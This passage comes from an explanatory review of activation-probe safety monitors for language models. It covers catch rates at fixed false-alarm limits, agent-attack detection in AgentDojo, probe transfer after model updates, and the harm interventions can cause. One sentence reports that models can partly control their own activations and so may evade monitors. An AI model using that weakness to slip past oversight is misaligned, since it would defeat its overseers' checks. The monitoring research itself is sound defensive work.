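Gao applied the same procedure to the high-stakes data from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, and to a test of whether a probe can predict when Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. The table shows the results for monitors that combine activations with text.

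| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at the 5% limit | Actual false alarms | Caught at the 10% limit | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusal | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Agent carries out an attack | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |

Gao had only 69 harmless examples to set the threshold for high-stakes input and had to leave a wide safety margin. This made the threshold stricter than necessary, so the monitor missed more cases.

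A monitor with a good AUROC could still miss every successful attack. Another AgentDojo monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. At the 5% limit, it caught none of the 38 cases where the agent carried out the attack. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore labels the AgentDojo results as insufficiently supported, although two more cases could hardly have changed the result for this monitor.

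In a fourth test, with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless tasks for setting the threshold. A 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 59, by the exact calculation behind the 3/n rule, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor raised no false alarms because, without a threshold, it could not raise any alarms.

A small difference in AUROC can hide a large difference at a strict threshold. On high-stakes input, adding activations to a text classifier raised the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but it raised the share of cases caught at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%. For refusals, the share rose from 61% to 72%. Studies that found activations only slightly better than text may have missed such a difference. However, the text classifier for high-stakes input used only simple features of the wording, and a capable language model might have closed the gap. In the AgentDojo test,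 activations added nothing at either limit.

A monitor with a lower AUROC can still perform better at the false-positive rate a developer plans to use. When Gao trained the refusal monitor specifically for false-positive rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught more refusals at the 10% limit (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory analysis on test data that Gao had already seen, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection worse. Still, a developer who knows roughly what false-positive rate is acceptable should compare monitors at that rate.

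### Updates to the model

A monitor can also become outdated when developers update the model, because the update changes the activations the monitor reads. Gao treats this as a separate problem from new tasks and cites Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*.

A probe can fail after an update even if the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose a probe has the weights (1, 1) and the old model's activation is (2, 1), which gives a score of 3 before the sigmoid. The updated model stores the two numbers in the opposite order and doubles what used to be the first, so its activation is (1, 4). Later layers compensate, and the output stays the same. The old probe now gives 5. A probe with the weights (1, 0.5) gives 3 again, and it matches the original score for every other activation too.

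Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that such a conversion exists under certain conditions. If two models give each possible next token the same score as each other on every input, a linear conversion plus a constant shift turns one model's final-layer activations into the other's. Any linear probe on one model then has an exact counterpart on the other, so a developer who knows the conversion can translate the probe without labelling new examples.

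Real updates change behaviour, and many probes read middle layers, which the proof doesn't cover. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs are similar but not identical. They report transferring safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labels for Mistral, using a method that shows where the transfer misses what a probe needs. Even after a good transfer, the threshold needs rechecking, since the updated model may give harmless tasks higher scores than the old one did.

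*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* found that models also have some influence over their own activations, so a monitor validated on cooperative models may be less accurate on uncooperative ones.

### When an accurate alarm does not help

Even an accurate alarm may make results worse if the response to it does harm. Gao did not measure the effects of intervening but cites *The Intervention Paradox* by Vasudev and colleagues, in which a critic that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94 could still lower their success rate when it intervened.

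Suppose an agent would complete 80 of 100 tasks without help. A monitor flags 18 of the 20 tasks that would fail and 8 of the 80 that would succeed, and the system interrupts the agent on each flagged task. If the interruptions rescue 3 of the 18 failing tasks but spoil 4 of the 8 successful ones, the agent completes 79 tasks instead of 80. Better predictions would spoil fewer tasks, but even a perfect monitor would gain little, because most failing tasks still fail after an interruption. Yuan and colleagues found much the same with mathematics problems.

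Blocking is different because it prevents a harmful action whether or not the agent could have done better. The drawbacks are the harmless work that the system blocks by mistake and the time reviewers spend. Gao measured neither, so we can't tell from the audit whether any of its monitors would be worth using.

When the stakes are low, a developer can directly measure the effect of intervening by doing so on a random half of the alarms and comparing the outcomes with those of the other half. If the actions could do serious harm, the developer can't let half of them proceed, and has to rely on simulated tasks and on reviewers' judgements of the runs that the system blocked.
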